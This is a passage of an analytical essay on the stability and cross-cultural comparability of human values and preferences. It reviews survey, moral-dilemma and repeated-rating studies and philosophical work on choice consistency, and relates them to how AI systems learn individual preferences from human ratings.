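But two strangers' lists would also correlate, because most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. When the researchers removed the ordering that the adolescents shared, the correlation fell to 0.45. The lower figure is the better guide to how much a learner that serves one person could learn about that person in particular, because it could predict the shared ordering without any data from them.

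As with the students' ratings of their satisfaction with life, some of this stability may come from people repeating a settled description of themselves.

### Family member, student, citizen

In *One and Not the Same*, Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012) tested whether a person reports the same values in different roles. Adolescents in Israel and Germany rated twelve qualities, such as being polite, ambitious or helpful, once as a family member, once as a student and once as an Israeli or a German. The qualities represented four values: conformity, self-direction, achievement and benevolence.

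Among 2,008 adolescents from the majority populations, those who valued something more than others did in one role also tended to value it more in the other roles. Daniel and colleagues report average correlations of 0.42 in Israel and 0.52 in Germany, although their averages for each value imply slightly higher figures. These correlations are much higher than those between single acts in different situations, which are usually between 0.1 and 0.2.

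The effect of the role itself is harder to estimate. In a pilot study, 48 adolescents answered the questionnaire twice, 24 days apart, and their scores for the same value in the same role correlated at 0.49. Changing the role therefore lowered the correlation barely more than waiting three weeks did. Daniel and colleagues reply that the adolescents rated all the roles in one sitting, so they could remember their earlier answers and chose to give different ones. Within a sitting, the reliability of the scores was about 0.65. Correcting for this reliability gives underlying correlations between roles of about 0.65 in Israel and 0.80 in Germany, so values seem to depend partly on the role, but less than the uncorrected correlations suggest.

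The results were very different for some minorities. Daniel and colleagues also studied 2,016 adolescents from four groups: Arab citizens of Israel, immigrants to Israel from the former Soviet Union, and immigrants to Germany from the former Soviet Union and from Turkey. These adolescents rated the qualities a fourth time, as members of their ethnic group. In Israel, these ratings agreed moderately with the others. In Germany, the correlations for conformity and self-direction were between −0.23 and −0.41, so adolescents who, as family members or students, valued conformity more than their peers did tended to value it less than their peers did as members of their ethnic group.

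Daniel and colleagues suggest that for these adolescents, conforming to the minority's culture is an act of independence from the majority's. The word "obedient" doesn't specify whom one obeys, so it may describe opposite wishes in different roles. A learner that averaged the ratings would treat such a person as indifferent to conformity.

*Value differentiation in adolescence* (2012), a companion study of 3,497 adolescents, found that values differed more between roles among older adolescents than among younger ones, and more among immigrants than among the majority group. If careless answering alone caused these differences, they should shrink with age.

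### How much do countries differ?

People in most countries rank values in roughly the same order. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared samples of the general population in 13 countries, and of teachers and students in more than 50. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism were consistently the most important values, and power, tradition and stimulation the least important. In 83 per cent of samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or more with the overall ranking across countries. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports a similar ranking in most of the societies studied in 82 countries, but substantial differences between individuals.

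Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, asked whether differences in people's answers come from individuals, cultures or the method of measurement. They used two of Schwartz's questionnaires, one given to 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries and the other to 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries. They also used data on 84,887 people in 62 countries from the World Values Survey, which has asked about subjects such as religion, family and politics since 1981.

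All three datasets showed more agreement than disagreement between countries. Only conformity values appeared to be shared by people within a country and to differ between countries. Fischer and Schwartz conclude that their results refute strong claims that culture determines values.

The World Values Survey is better known for a map that places countries by how traditional or secular their people's answers are, and by how much people emphasize survival or self-expression. Protestant Europe, Latin America and the Confucian countries each occupy their own part of the map. The map is compatible with the finding of agreement, despite appearing to contradict it, because it plots only each country's average, which hides the differences between its people. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) combined 558 studies that used a different set of cultural values, and estimated that about 80 per cent of the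 variation was within countries.

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) presents the Global Preference Survey, which measured the economic preferences of 80,000 people in 76 countries. Those countries together contain about 90 per cent of the world's population. For most preferences, the survey combined people's self-ratings with their hypothetical choices about sums of money scaled to local incomes.

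Differences between countries made up 7 to 13.5 per cent of the variation in the answers. The rest was within countries, but it includes random error, so the true share between countries is higher, as Falk and colleagues point out. Dividing the observed share by the reliability of the answers corrects for this. The table shows the result for a reliability of 0.55, which is typical of such questions, and for a very pessimistic 0.33.

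| | Observed share between countries | If reliability is 0.55 | If reliability is 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 25% | 41% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 22% | 37% |
| Returning favours | 12.0% | 22% | 36% |
| Risk taking | 9.0% | 16% | 27% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 15% | 25% |
| Punishing unfairness | 7.0% | 13% | 21% |

Even in the last column, most of the variation is within countries. If 10 per cent of the variation is between countries, two people from the same country typically differ by about 95 per cent as much as two people from different countries. Yet about four-fifths of country pairs had averages that differed by a statistically significant amount, because a sample of a thousand people is large enough to detect a small difference.

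Surveys also disagree about which countries score high on a given preference. Falk and colleagues compared country averages from their Global Preference Survey with those from similar questions in the World Values Survey. The correlation was 0.49 for trust, 0.32 for risk taking, 0.20 for altruism and only 0.09 for patience. Patience may correlate so weakly because the World Values Survey asks whether children should learn thrift, which isn't the same as being patient oneself. A well-known index of "long-term orientation" makes Eastern Europeans and Asians look considerably more patient than the Global Preference Survey does.

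### Who should the car spare?

Ratings depend on how people use the scale, but this is less of a problem when people choose between two outcomes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million such choices from over 2.3 million visitors to a website. Each visitor saw pictures of a self-driving car about to crash and chose which of two groups it should spare. The groups differed in features such as size, age, sex, social status, and whether they were crossing legally.

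Visitors strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so visitors spared the young about three times in four. Among the nearly half a million visitors who also described themselves, age, sex, education, income, and political and religious views did not reverse any preference, and none of these traits changed a preference by as much as 0.1 on the same scale.

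Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found that they fell into three broad clusters. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in an Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a Southern one, which includes Latin America. The clusters also appeared among people who had looked only at the pictures, so translation can't explain them.

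These clusters don't show how much of the variation is between countries. Awad and colleagues standardized the countries' preferences before grouping them, which makes a small difference look as large as a big one. A session of 13 dilemmas contains only two that focus on age, too few to measure one visitor's preference well. The visitors also chose to take part, so they probably don't represent their countries, especially countries where few people use the internet.

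Bago, Kovacs and colleagues tested whether changing the situation changes people's judgements in the same way everywhere in *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (2022). In the trolley dilemma, someone can save several people from a runaway tram by causing another person's death. In earlier experiments, Americans found this less acceptable if the person used physical force, such as pushing the victim, especially if the death was the means of saving the others rather than a side effect.

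The researchers repeated the experiments with more than 20,000 people in 45 countries. Physical force made the sacrifice less acceptable in Western, Eastern and Southern countries. The evidence that intention strengthens this effect was clear in Western countries but inconclusive in the other two groups, where the result depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

Bago and colleagues found no strong association between these judgements and how individualistic a country is, but visitors to the Moral Machine from individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives. The two studies used different dilemmas and samples, so neither result is a safe basis for a general claim about individualism. The effect of physical force is more reliable because it compares answers to two versions of a dilemma within each country. A tendency to find everything acceptable would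 raise both answers and cancel out.

### Equal values, unequal averages

Comparing countries' averages has no such protection. Researchers describe a person's answer to a survey question as

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The value is what the researchers want to measure. The loading is how much the answer rises when the value rises by one point, and the intercept is the average answer people would give if the value were zero. Measurement invariance means that the loadings and intercepts are the same in every country.

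Suppose conformity has a true average of 5 in two countries, and researchers ask people how important obedience is. The loading is 0.5 in both countries, but the intercept is 1.0 in one and 1.8 in the other, where the translator chose a word closer to "well-behaved". The average answers will be 3.5 and 4.3, though people in the two countries value conformity equally. Interviewing more people would make this misleading difference look more certain.

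Centring, which subtracts each person's average from their answers, fully removes a false difference only if it affects every question equally. If everyone in the second country answered 0.8 higher on every question, centring would remove the difference. But if only one value out of ten is affected, a person's average rises by just 0.08, and 0.72 of the false difference remains.

Unequal loadings cause a different problem. If the loading were 0.2 in one country and 0.5 in another, two people whose values differed by two points would give answers 0.4 apart in the first and 1.0 apart in the second. People in the first country would then appear to have more similar values. Researchers therefore test for invariance in three steps.

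| Level of invariance | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which value | Whether the same values exist |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How a value relates to age, income or other values |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Countries' averages |

Large surveys often reach the metric level but not the scalar one. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (2014) reports that researchers using the European Social Survey's 21 questions about values could distinguish only seven values, after merging some neighbours on the circle. These seven had equal loadings but unequal intercepts.

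Newer questionnaires do better. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested one with 53,472 people in 32 language versions in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (2022). It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and almost all the values reached the metric level. In a smaller comparison of eight countries, only ten of the 19 passed the strict test for equal intercepts. All 19 passed a looser test that allows small differences between intercepts, but researchers still disagree about how small those differences must be.

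Failures are common outside values research too. Maassen and colleagues (2023) ran 174 tests on published data from psychology, where researchers had compared averages across groups or occasions. Only 26 per cent reached the scalar level, and 58 per cent failed even the configural one. The 2026 review judged Schwartz's portrait questionnaires the best of five instruments for measuring his values, but mainly because answers to questions about the same value agree with each other within a country, which doesn't show that the intercepts are equal across countries.

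Alemán and Woods (2016) tested the scales behind the World Values Survey's map and found them comparable only among a small number of rich democracies. Welzel and colleagues (2021) replied that the tests are too strict. In their view, a country's average is valid if it correlates as expected with things outside the survey, such as how democratic the country is. Awad and colleagues defend the Moral Machine in a similar way. Such correlations are evidence that the averages contain information, but a biased average can also correlate as expected. If educated people interpret a question differently, for example, the bias will correlate with everything that education correlates with.

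### Extreme answers and nearby comparisons

A response style is a habit of using a scale in a certain way, whatever the question. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) compared more than 5,000 secondary school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the middle of the scale more often than the North Americans did, and the Americans chose the ends more often than any other group. These differences were small and did not change the comparisons between countries. Centring would not remove them, because someone who prefers the ends of the scale gives both higher high ratings and lower low ratings.

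People also have to decide what counts as "very" important, and they often do so by comparing themselves with those around them, which is called the reference-group effect. A woman who saves a tenth of her income may call herself patient if her neighbors save less and impatient if they save more. If everyone judged themselves this way, every country would have about the same average score, however much the countries differed.

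Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) noted that questionnaires did not show East Asians to be more collectivistic than North Americans, although experts agreed that they were. When the researchers told people which group to compare themselves with, the expected differences grew. Differences were also larger between people from different cultural backgrounds living in the same country than between people in different countries, presumably because those in the same country compared themselves with the same neighbours.

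The reference-group effect could undermine the finding that countries mostly agree, because it would make them look alike. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this effect and for response styles, and ruled out both as explanations of their results. Falk and colleagues asked people how good they were at mathematics, but used the answers only within countries because people in different countries might interpret the question differently. The same could be true of people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, which make up about half of the study's risk measure, and of its measures of trust and punishing unfairness, which consist entirely of self-ratings.

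The shared ordering of values is less vulnerable to these problems than the averages are. A faulty translation might move a value up or down a place in one country, but it is very unlikely to put benevolence above power in nearly all of them. People may still rate benevolence highly partly because it sounds better than power in every language. The surveys are therefore better evidence of what people almost everywhere say is important than of how much they would give up for it.

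The differences between countries are probably moderate, but their size is uncertain. Random error and the reference-group effect make them look smaller, while unequal intercepts can create differences that aren't real. Without a test of the intercepts, a gap of a few tenths of a point between two countries' raw averages is weak evidence that their people value different things. Developers who pool ratings of AI answers from several countries have a similar problem if raters understand "helpful" differently.

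### Differences between countries and changes in one person

A learner can't treat countries as a ready-made set of varied situations, because the people differ as well as their circumstances. Learning what Ann values requires varying her circumstances while she stays the same. Comparing countries and comparing Ann's choices across situations can even give opposite results, as an invented example shows.

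| | Share of meals with friends | Tip with friends | Tip alone | Average tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90% | 12% | 8% | 11.6% |
| Country B | 10% | 20% | 16% | 16.4% |

Diners in both countries tip four percentage points more when they are with friends. But people in country A eat with friends far more often and tip less on average, so a researcher who saw only the first and last columns might wrongly conclude that eating with friends makes people tip less. Similarly, Falk and colleagues found that people tend to take more risks in countries where people are more patient, with a correlation of 0.23, but this doesn't show that Ann would take more risks if she became more patient.

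Similarly, finding that people in every country rank benevolence above power doesn't show that each person does so in every role. The adolescents in Germany who valued conformity in one role and not in another could have done so even if the country's average never changed.

Surveys of many countries still give a learner a useful starting point. Before it has seen Ann do anything, it can assume that she cares more about her friends than about power over them, and it will usually be right. Knowing her country improves the guess only a little. If countries account for 10 per cent of the variation in some preference, using her country's average instead of the world's reduces the typical error by about 5 per cent.

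## How often do people contradict themselves in the data used to train AI?

Knowing a person's country improves predictions about their preferences only a little, so an assistant has to learn mostly from that person's own answers. But developers usually ask each question once, so they can't tell whether someone who prefers one reply to another on Monday would still prefer it on Friday. A few researchers have asked the same people the same questions again, which gives a rough idea of how many answers would change.

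### Who should get the kidney?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order. The results cover 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

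When almost everyone agreed about a pair, people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On controversial pairs, they departed from it 10 to 18 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study never changed their answer to a repeated pair.

These changes don't look accidental. Participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer over controversial answers that differed from their usual one, a median of 8 seconds instead of 6.

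*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is the main study and covers 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Each session again had 60 pairs, and the six repeated pairs appeared twice per session, as in the larger of the two earlier studies. People departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They were less consistent when the features were evenly split, and when a model of their other choices rated the two patients as nearly tied.

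Two answers from the same person conflict more often than either one departs from that person's usual answer. Suppose someone departs from their usual answer at random 15 per cent of the time. Their two answers agree if both are the usual one (0.85², or 72.25 per cent) or both depart from it (0.15², or 2.25 per cent), for a total of 74.5 per cent. A developer who asked twice would therefore get contradictory answers about a quarter of the time.

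The measure also counts whichever patient someone chooses more often as their usual answer, so a person who tossed a coin each time would appear to depart from it only 34 to 38 per cent of the time, on average, over six to ten presentations. Instability of 20 per cent is therefore more than half of what chance would produce.

### Wavering answers and changing rules

People can change their answers without changing how they decide. Someone who always weighs years of life gained against time on the waiting list may still change their answer when two patients come out almost equal. Conversely, someone might stop caring about waiting time and start caring about dependants, but keep choosing the same patient in a repeated pair because both features favour that patient.

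Keswani and colleagues looked for changed rules by fitting a simple model to each person's 60 choices in each session. They then compared the choices that the models from different sessions predicted for 10,000 random pairs. They split people at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted rule | People | How the fitted rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
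| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied increasingly on the most important feature |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Changed little and used many features throughout |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Shifted weight between many features |

Splitting people at the median puts about half of them in each group no matter how steady they are, so the table can't show how many people really changed their rule. Sixty choices is also a small sample for estimating the weights of eight features, and a few inconsistent answers could make a constant rule look different between sessions.

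Boerstler and colleagues measured part of this problem with a simulated chooser that always followed the same rule. In their larger study, models fitted to its separate sessions agreed on 88.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 79.6 per cent for models fitted to real people's sessions. The fitting alone could therefore account for more than half of the apparent disagreement between a real person's sessions. A person who followed a constant rule but gave some random answers would have scored below 88.6 per cent.

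Comparing sessions over time gives better evidence of real change. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement between two sessions fell slightly as the gap between them grew, whereas random wavering at a constant rate would have lowered agreement equally for every pair. For the least steady group, a model trained on one session also tended to make more errors the further ahead it had to predict, and this was clear for three of the four sessions used for training. Either these people's rules were drifting or their answers were becoming more random as they got tired.

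Instability also makes people harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices, the error rate was 0.16 higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The gap was 0.05 for a language model trained on everyone's choices together, but that model made more errors in every group. Some of the 0.16 is unavoidable. If a person departs at random from their usual answer 15 per cent of the time, even a model that always predicts the usual answer will mispredict about 15 per cent of their answers.

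### Rating the same AI answer twice

The kidney choices resemble the comparisons developers collect for RLHF, but their subject is unusual. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is closer to everyday use of an assistant. Participants compared pairs of new answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time.

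By the earlier arithmetic, 68 per cent agreement is what we would expect if people departed from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The true rate may be lower, because people could also switch to "about the same", which isn't a full reversal. People agreed with their first judgement in 73.9 per cent of the 46 comparisons where they had called an answer much better, and in 58.6 per cent of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that difference could be chance, although it fits the finding that people waver more over close choices.

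People seem to give the same answer more reliably when the question is concrete. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), an Italian and a German rater judged the same spoken descriptions of video twice. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between their first and second judgments was 0.72 and 0.80 for overall quality, and similar for English wording, but only 0.04 for whether a description left out necessary context.

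*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had raters judge how similar two AI answers were, then showed them some pairs again in reverse order. The raters gave exactly the same rating on a five-point scale in 19 of 24 cases for meaning and 16 of 24 for overall similarity. Because they were judging similarity, the results show how consistently people rate text, but not how stable their preferences are.

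### Contradictions in two large datasets

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two sets of ratings collected by other researchers for contradictions. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, with each answer scored from 1 to 100. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings from 100 people in the United States, who scored 150 requests to an AI from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

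Ghafouri and colleagues used software that turns each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They paired prompts from the same rater when their lists had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the rater's scores were at least 15 points apart.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
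| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The two PRISM percentages could both be right if a few consistent raters supplied most of the pairs. Suppose one rater has 80 pairs, 4 of them inconsistent, and two others each have 10 pairs, 6 of them inconsistent. Overall, 16 per cent of the pairs are inconsistent, but for the median rater, 60 per cent are.

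The paper's appendix suggests a different explanation. It reports a check on PRISM that used the same similarity threshold but covered 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9 per cent were inconsistent. The median of 56.4 per cent and the average gap of 23.7 points that Ghafouri and colleagues report for PRISM probably both come from this larger set. If four-fifths of the gaps were below 15 points, the others would have to average about 60 to produce that average, but the exact repeats they examined most closely averaged 35.

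A more serious problem is that many of these pairs aren't contradictions. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers, and raters were supposed to give different answers different scores. The larger set may contain many more such pairs, because Kirk and colleagues showed people up to four models' answers to each opening message. Four answers make six pairs, so 8,011 conversations could produce about 48,000. The 56.4 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

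The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of similar requests, and nobody scored the same request twice. Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of those pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, one request was worse, so a careful rater should have given it a higher score. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" score gaps, the rater did give the worse request the higher score, and the paper's later analysis counts these as consistent.

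The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. Raters' scores for the two versions differed by more than 15 points in about 29 per cent of cases, and by more than 30 in 17 per cent. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. However, this tests whether rewording changes people's scores, not whether they repeat their answers when the wording stays the same.

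### Forty-four contradictions

Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to explain why people contradict themselves. They examined the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion about the task and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. For example, the researchers classified it as a non-attitude when someone scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. They classified it as a constructed preference when another person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

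The 57 per cent figure for non-attitudes covers only these 44 pairs, all of which were already at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common each type is among ratings in general. Their classification also depended on whether they thought anyone could have a stable preference about such content. They thought nobody could about greetings and thanks, so it isn't surprising that they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes.

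People may have seen some of the repeated answers at the same time. After the opening message, PRISM showed people two answers from the same model at once, and a model sometimes produces the same text twice. One of the 44 cases is a reply that refers to investing advice from earlier in the conversation, and that reply is unlikely to have recurred word for word on another day. A person who sees two identical answers side by side might not bother to score both carefully.

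### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each PluriHarms rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation in random groups of that rater's scores. But Li and colleagues deliberately included requests of very different severity in PluriHarms. A rater who distinguishes mild privacy requests from serious ones can therefore look less consistent than one who scores them all 80.

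The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher, or stricter, than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive, so their errors don't cancel out. But strict raters may look consistent partly because scores can't go above 100. Suppose two people see the same differences between five serious requests, but one is 30 points stricter. The lenient rater gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. Without the limit, the strict rater would give 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130. With it, they give 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, so their scores vary much less than the lenient rater's.

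Dividing by each person's usual variation corrects for raters who use a narrow range everywhere, but not fully for those whose scores bunch at the top only in the most serious themes.

The figure of 18.6 per cent is also hard to reproduce. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether a request scored above 50. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdicts on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3 per cent), and drawing them only from the less consistent half reversed 11. The total is 28, or 18.7 per cent, so the 18.6 per cent figure may combine both.

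Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests. On these, a panel that is 13 points stricter could easily reach a different verdict even if everyone on it were equally consistent. A fairer test would compare consistent and inconsistent raters who are equally strict on average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, would produce a better reward model.

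### Reflection or fatigue?

Only some changes of answer should affect what an AI system learns. For example, two participants in the kidney study, Mia and Tom, might both start by weighing five features of each patient and, by the last session, consider only how many years of life each patient would gain. Mia has thought about it and decided that nothing else should count, while Tom is tired of reading the descriptions. Their choices could be identical, even though an assistant should follow the preferences Mia showed in her last session and those Tom showed in his first.

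Keswani and colleagues found that some people came to rely on fewer features, which either fatigue or a clearer view of what matters could explain. It is also unclear why some people wavered, since they may not have formed a view yet or may prefer to consider each case afresh. Boerstler and colleagues add that someone who finds two patients equally deserving can choose one now and the other later without having changed their mind.

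Other clues narrow the possibilities but don't settle the matter. People in the smaller kidney studies almost never changed their answers on easy pairs, so they weren't careless throughout. But a moment's inattention matters more in a close case, where misreading one number can change the answer. Slow answers suggest effort, but a close choice would take longer even for someone whose rule never changed. Repeating the questions more often can distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one, but a shortcut adopted out of boredom can also last.

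Keswani and colleagues therefore want researchers to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. But reasons can mislead too, since the people with the steadiest answers in their study tended to say they used more features than their choices suggested.

Another reply is that developers only need better models of noise, which could estimate how strict each rater is, how often they make mistakes and how hard each question is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these tools exist, but object that a missing opinion, a reaction to wording and a misunderstood task need different treatment. They also argue that standard noise models work poorly when errors lean towards leniency. This objection is weaker, because a model can correct for raters who are consistently lenient.

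Better noise models would also help with a weakness in the standard formula for reward models, which cannot distinguish a firm preference with occasional mistakes from a mild preference. If Ann firmly prefers answer A but slips 15 per cent of the time, she chooses A 85 per cent of the time. Ben never slips, but he prefers A only mildly and also chooses it 85 per cent of the time. The formula gives A the same lead, 1.73 points, in both cases. Repeating some easy questions would help to tell them apart, since Ann would slip on those too and Ben would not. But even if the assistant knew how often people slip, it would not know to trust Mia's last session and Tom's first.

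## When is a change of choice with context part of what a person values?

If asked why she now looks only at the years of life each patient would gain, Mia could defend the change. Tom would probably admit that he was tired. Choices that differ between situations raise the same problem as choices that differ between weeks, because some differences are accidents and others are what the person's values require.

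A recurring pattern isn't enough to show whether a change of choice reflects what a person values or is a side effect of the method. The student who priced the riskier bet higher all three times, but never chose it, was very consistent, yet his pattern looks more like a side effect than something he cared about.

### The last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who would like an apple. She takes one if the basket holds two, but takes nothing if it holds only one, because she thinks it rude to take the last apple.

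Her choices break a standard rule of consistency that someone who picks an option from a menu should still pick it after other options are removed. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, label taking nothing x, taking an apple y and taking another apple z. She chooses y from {x, y, z} but x from {x, y}.

Ann's choices show exactly this pattern if adding the unwanted third hotel makes her switch from the cheap hotel to the better-rated one. An observer who saw only the letters could not tell her from the polite guest. But an assistant should respect the guest's manners, while it has no obvious reason to copy a choice that depended on a hotel Ann didn't want.

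Sen's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Two choices can conflict only if they are choices between the same options.
2. Whether two options are the same depends on what the person cares about. For this guest, taking the last apple is not the same as taking one of two.
3. A record of choices does not show what the person cares about.

He concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking beyond the choices themselves, to the person's objectives, values or norms.

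The third premise is the easiest to doubt. An observer could watch the guest at home, and if she takes the last apple when alone, good manners become a likelier explanation. But the observer chose this test because company seemed likely to matter and the colour of the basket did not. Observing more choices narrows down the explanations only if the observer makes assumptions like these.

In another of Sen's examples, the menu changes what a person believes. Someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura explain that the person's preferences are about consequences, and the offer of cocaine shows that accepting would mean having tea in a house where people take drugs. The person's choice therefore changes without any change in how they rank the consequences.

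Bossert and Suzumura also propose a way to keep a stable preference in the apple case. For each menu, they list the options that a norm forbids and check whether the person's choices among the permitted options fit a single ranking. The guest passes this check because she always prefers an apple to nothing and the norm forbids only the last apple. But their method accepts any norm that leaves at least one option open on each menu, so any behaviour passes if the norm forbids everything except what the person picked.

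### Dividing the options too finely

Redescribing the options can make the test of consistency just as uninformative. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome discusses a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because turning down the mountains would be cowardly.

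Maurice's preferences are circular until we treat "staying at home" as two options, depending on which trip he turns down. He then has an ordinary ranking, from most to least preferred: staying at home instead of visiting Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering.

This is plausible for Maurice, but the same kind of redescription works for anyone. If tea on Monday and tea on Tuesday are different options, no choice on Tuesday can contradict one on Monday. The claim that people have stable preferences would then be true whatever they did. It would also be useless to a learner, because nothing it saw on Monday would apply to Tuesday. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović criticises attempts to rescue the rules of consistency in this way and cites Broome's warning that they can leave the rules with no content.

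Broome counts two options as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice gives Maurice a reason to care which trip he turned down, so his evening at home can be split into separate options, one for each trip he could have turned down. The day of the week usually gives no reason to prefer one cup of tea to another, so Monday's tea and Tuesday's tea count as the same option.

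An objection to Broome's rule is that it puts a value judgement into the description, since someone has to decide which preferences are rational before anyone can check for consistency. Suppose a woman joins dinners for eight or twelve but refuses to be the thirteenth guest. An observer who thinks this is superstition would call her inconsistent, but to her the dinners are different. An AI system that used the rule would need a list of acceptable reasons, which its developers would have to write or let the system learn from somebody.

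Broome might accept this, because he used the argument against the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. If coherence has content only once we have ruled out some preferences as irrational, coherence can't be the only requirement. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) replies that decision theory assumes that a description of the options contains everything relevant to the person choosing, and doesn't address whether the description is legitimate. This reply leaves the theory intact, but a learner would still have to find out what is relevant to the thirteenth guest.

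### Separating frames from options

Economists who study inconsistent choices usually describe a situation in two parts. Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein (2008) write it as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) separate the available options from "ancillary conditions", which may affect the choice but are treated by a planner as irrelevant to what is good for the person.

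*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) explains Bernheim and Rangel's rule for conflicting choices. The rule ranks one object above another only if the person's choice between them stays the same when the ancillary conditions change. Otherwise it gives no ranking.

An experiment with coffee mugs shows how much this leaves out. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others received the mug first and then said at which prices they would sell it, and their median was $7.12. Suppose one student would have given $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, she prefers the mug to $3 and prefers $8 to the mug. The rule doesn't rank the mug against $5, because her choice there depends on whether she already has the mug.

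Bernheim and Rangel suggest resolving more of the cases where choices conflict by discarding "suspect" choices, meaning those people made when something impaired their ability to attend, process information or act as they wished. This works well for someone who misread a form, but less well for the mug, because neither version of the question seems to impair anyone.

In a field experiment, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the snacks would arrive at the same time of day. Perhaps hungry people think too much about food, or perhaps people who have just eaten can't imagine being hungry. Until we know which, we can't say which choices are a poor guide to what the workers value.

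The rule also requires someone to decide first what counts as a frame. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the example of a person who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season is not a frame, because it changes which of the two the person prefers. But this is an assumption about the person's preferences, and we would observe the same choices if the season were a frame. Economists therefore face the same problem as Broome, although they assign the judgement to a planner.

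Evidence can sometimes help with that judgement. When a company enrols new employees in its pension plan unless they opt out, the employees may take the default as advice, in which case it is information and not merely a frame. Goldin and Reck point out that, if so, employees who had joined before automatic enrolment should have moved their contributions towards the new default rate, but they didn't.

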